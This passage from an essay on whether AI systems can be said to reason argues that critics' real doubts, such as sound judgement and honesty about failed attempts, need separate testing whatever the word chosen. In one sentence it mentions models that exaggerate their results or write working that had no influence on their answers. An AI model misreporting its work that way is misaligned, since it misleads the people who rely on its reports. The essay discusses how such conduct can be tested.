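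The argument succeeds against anyone who now says AI can't reason and has nothing more specific in mind. The proof should also embarrass any critics who used "reasoning" to mean solving hard new problems by valid steps and then changed the meaning when a machine did that. But most doubts about open-ended work and stated reasoning don't depend on the word "reasoning". Experiments can show whether a model exaggerates its results or writes working that had no influence on its answer, and this matters to people who rely on the model, whatever we call its abilities.

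A defender of AI reasoning could reply that critics should then state those doubts and accept the word "reasoning". That would be clearer, but, as Freiesleben warns, people who hear a model called a good reasoner will assume it has abilities that nobody has tested. If a person proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would be good evidence of sound judgement about which mathematical ideas to pursue, and perhaps of honesty about failed attempts. For AI we have to test these things separately. The partners in the law firm could agree that their system reasons and still have good reason to read every contract.
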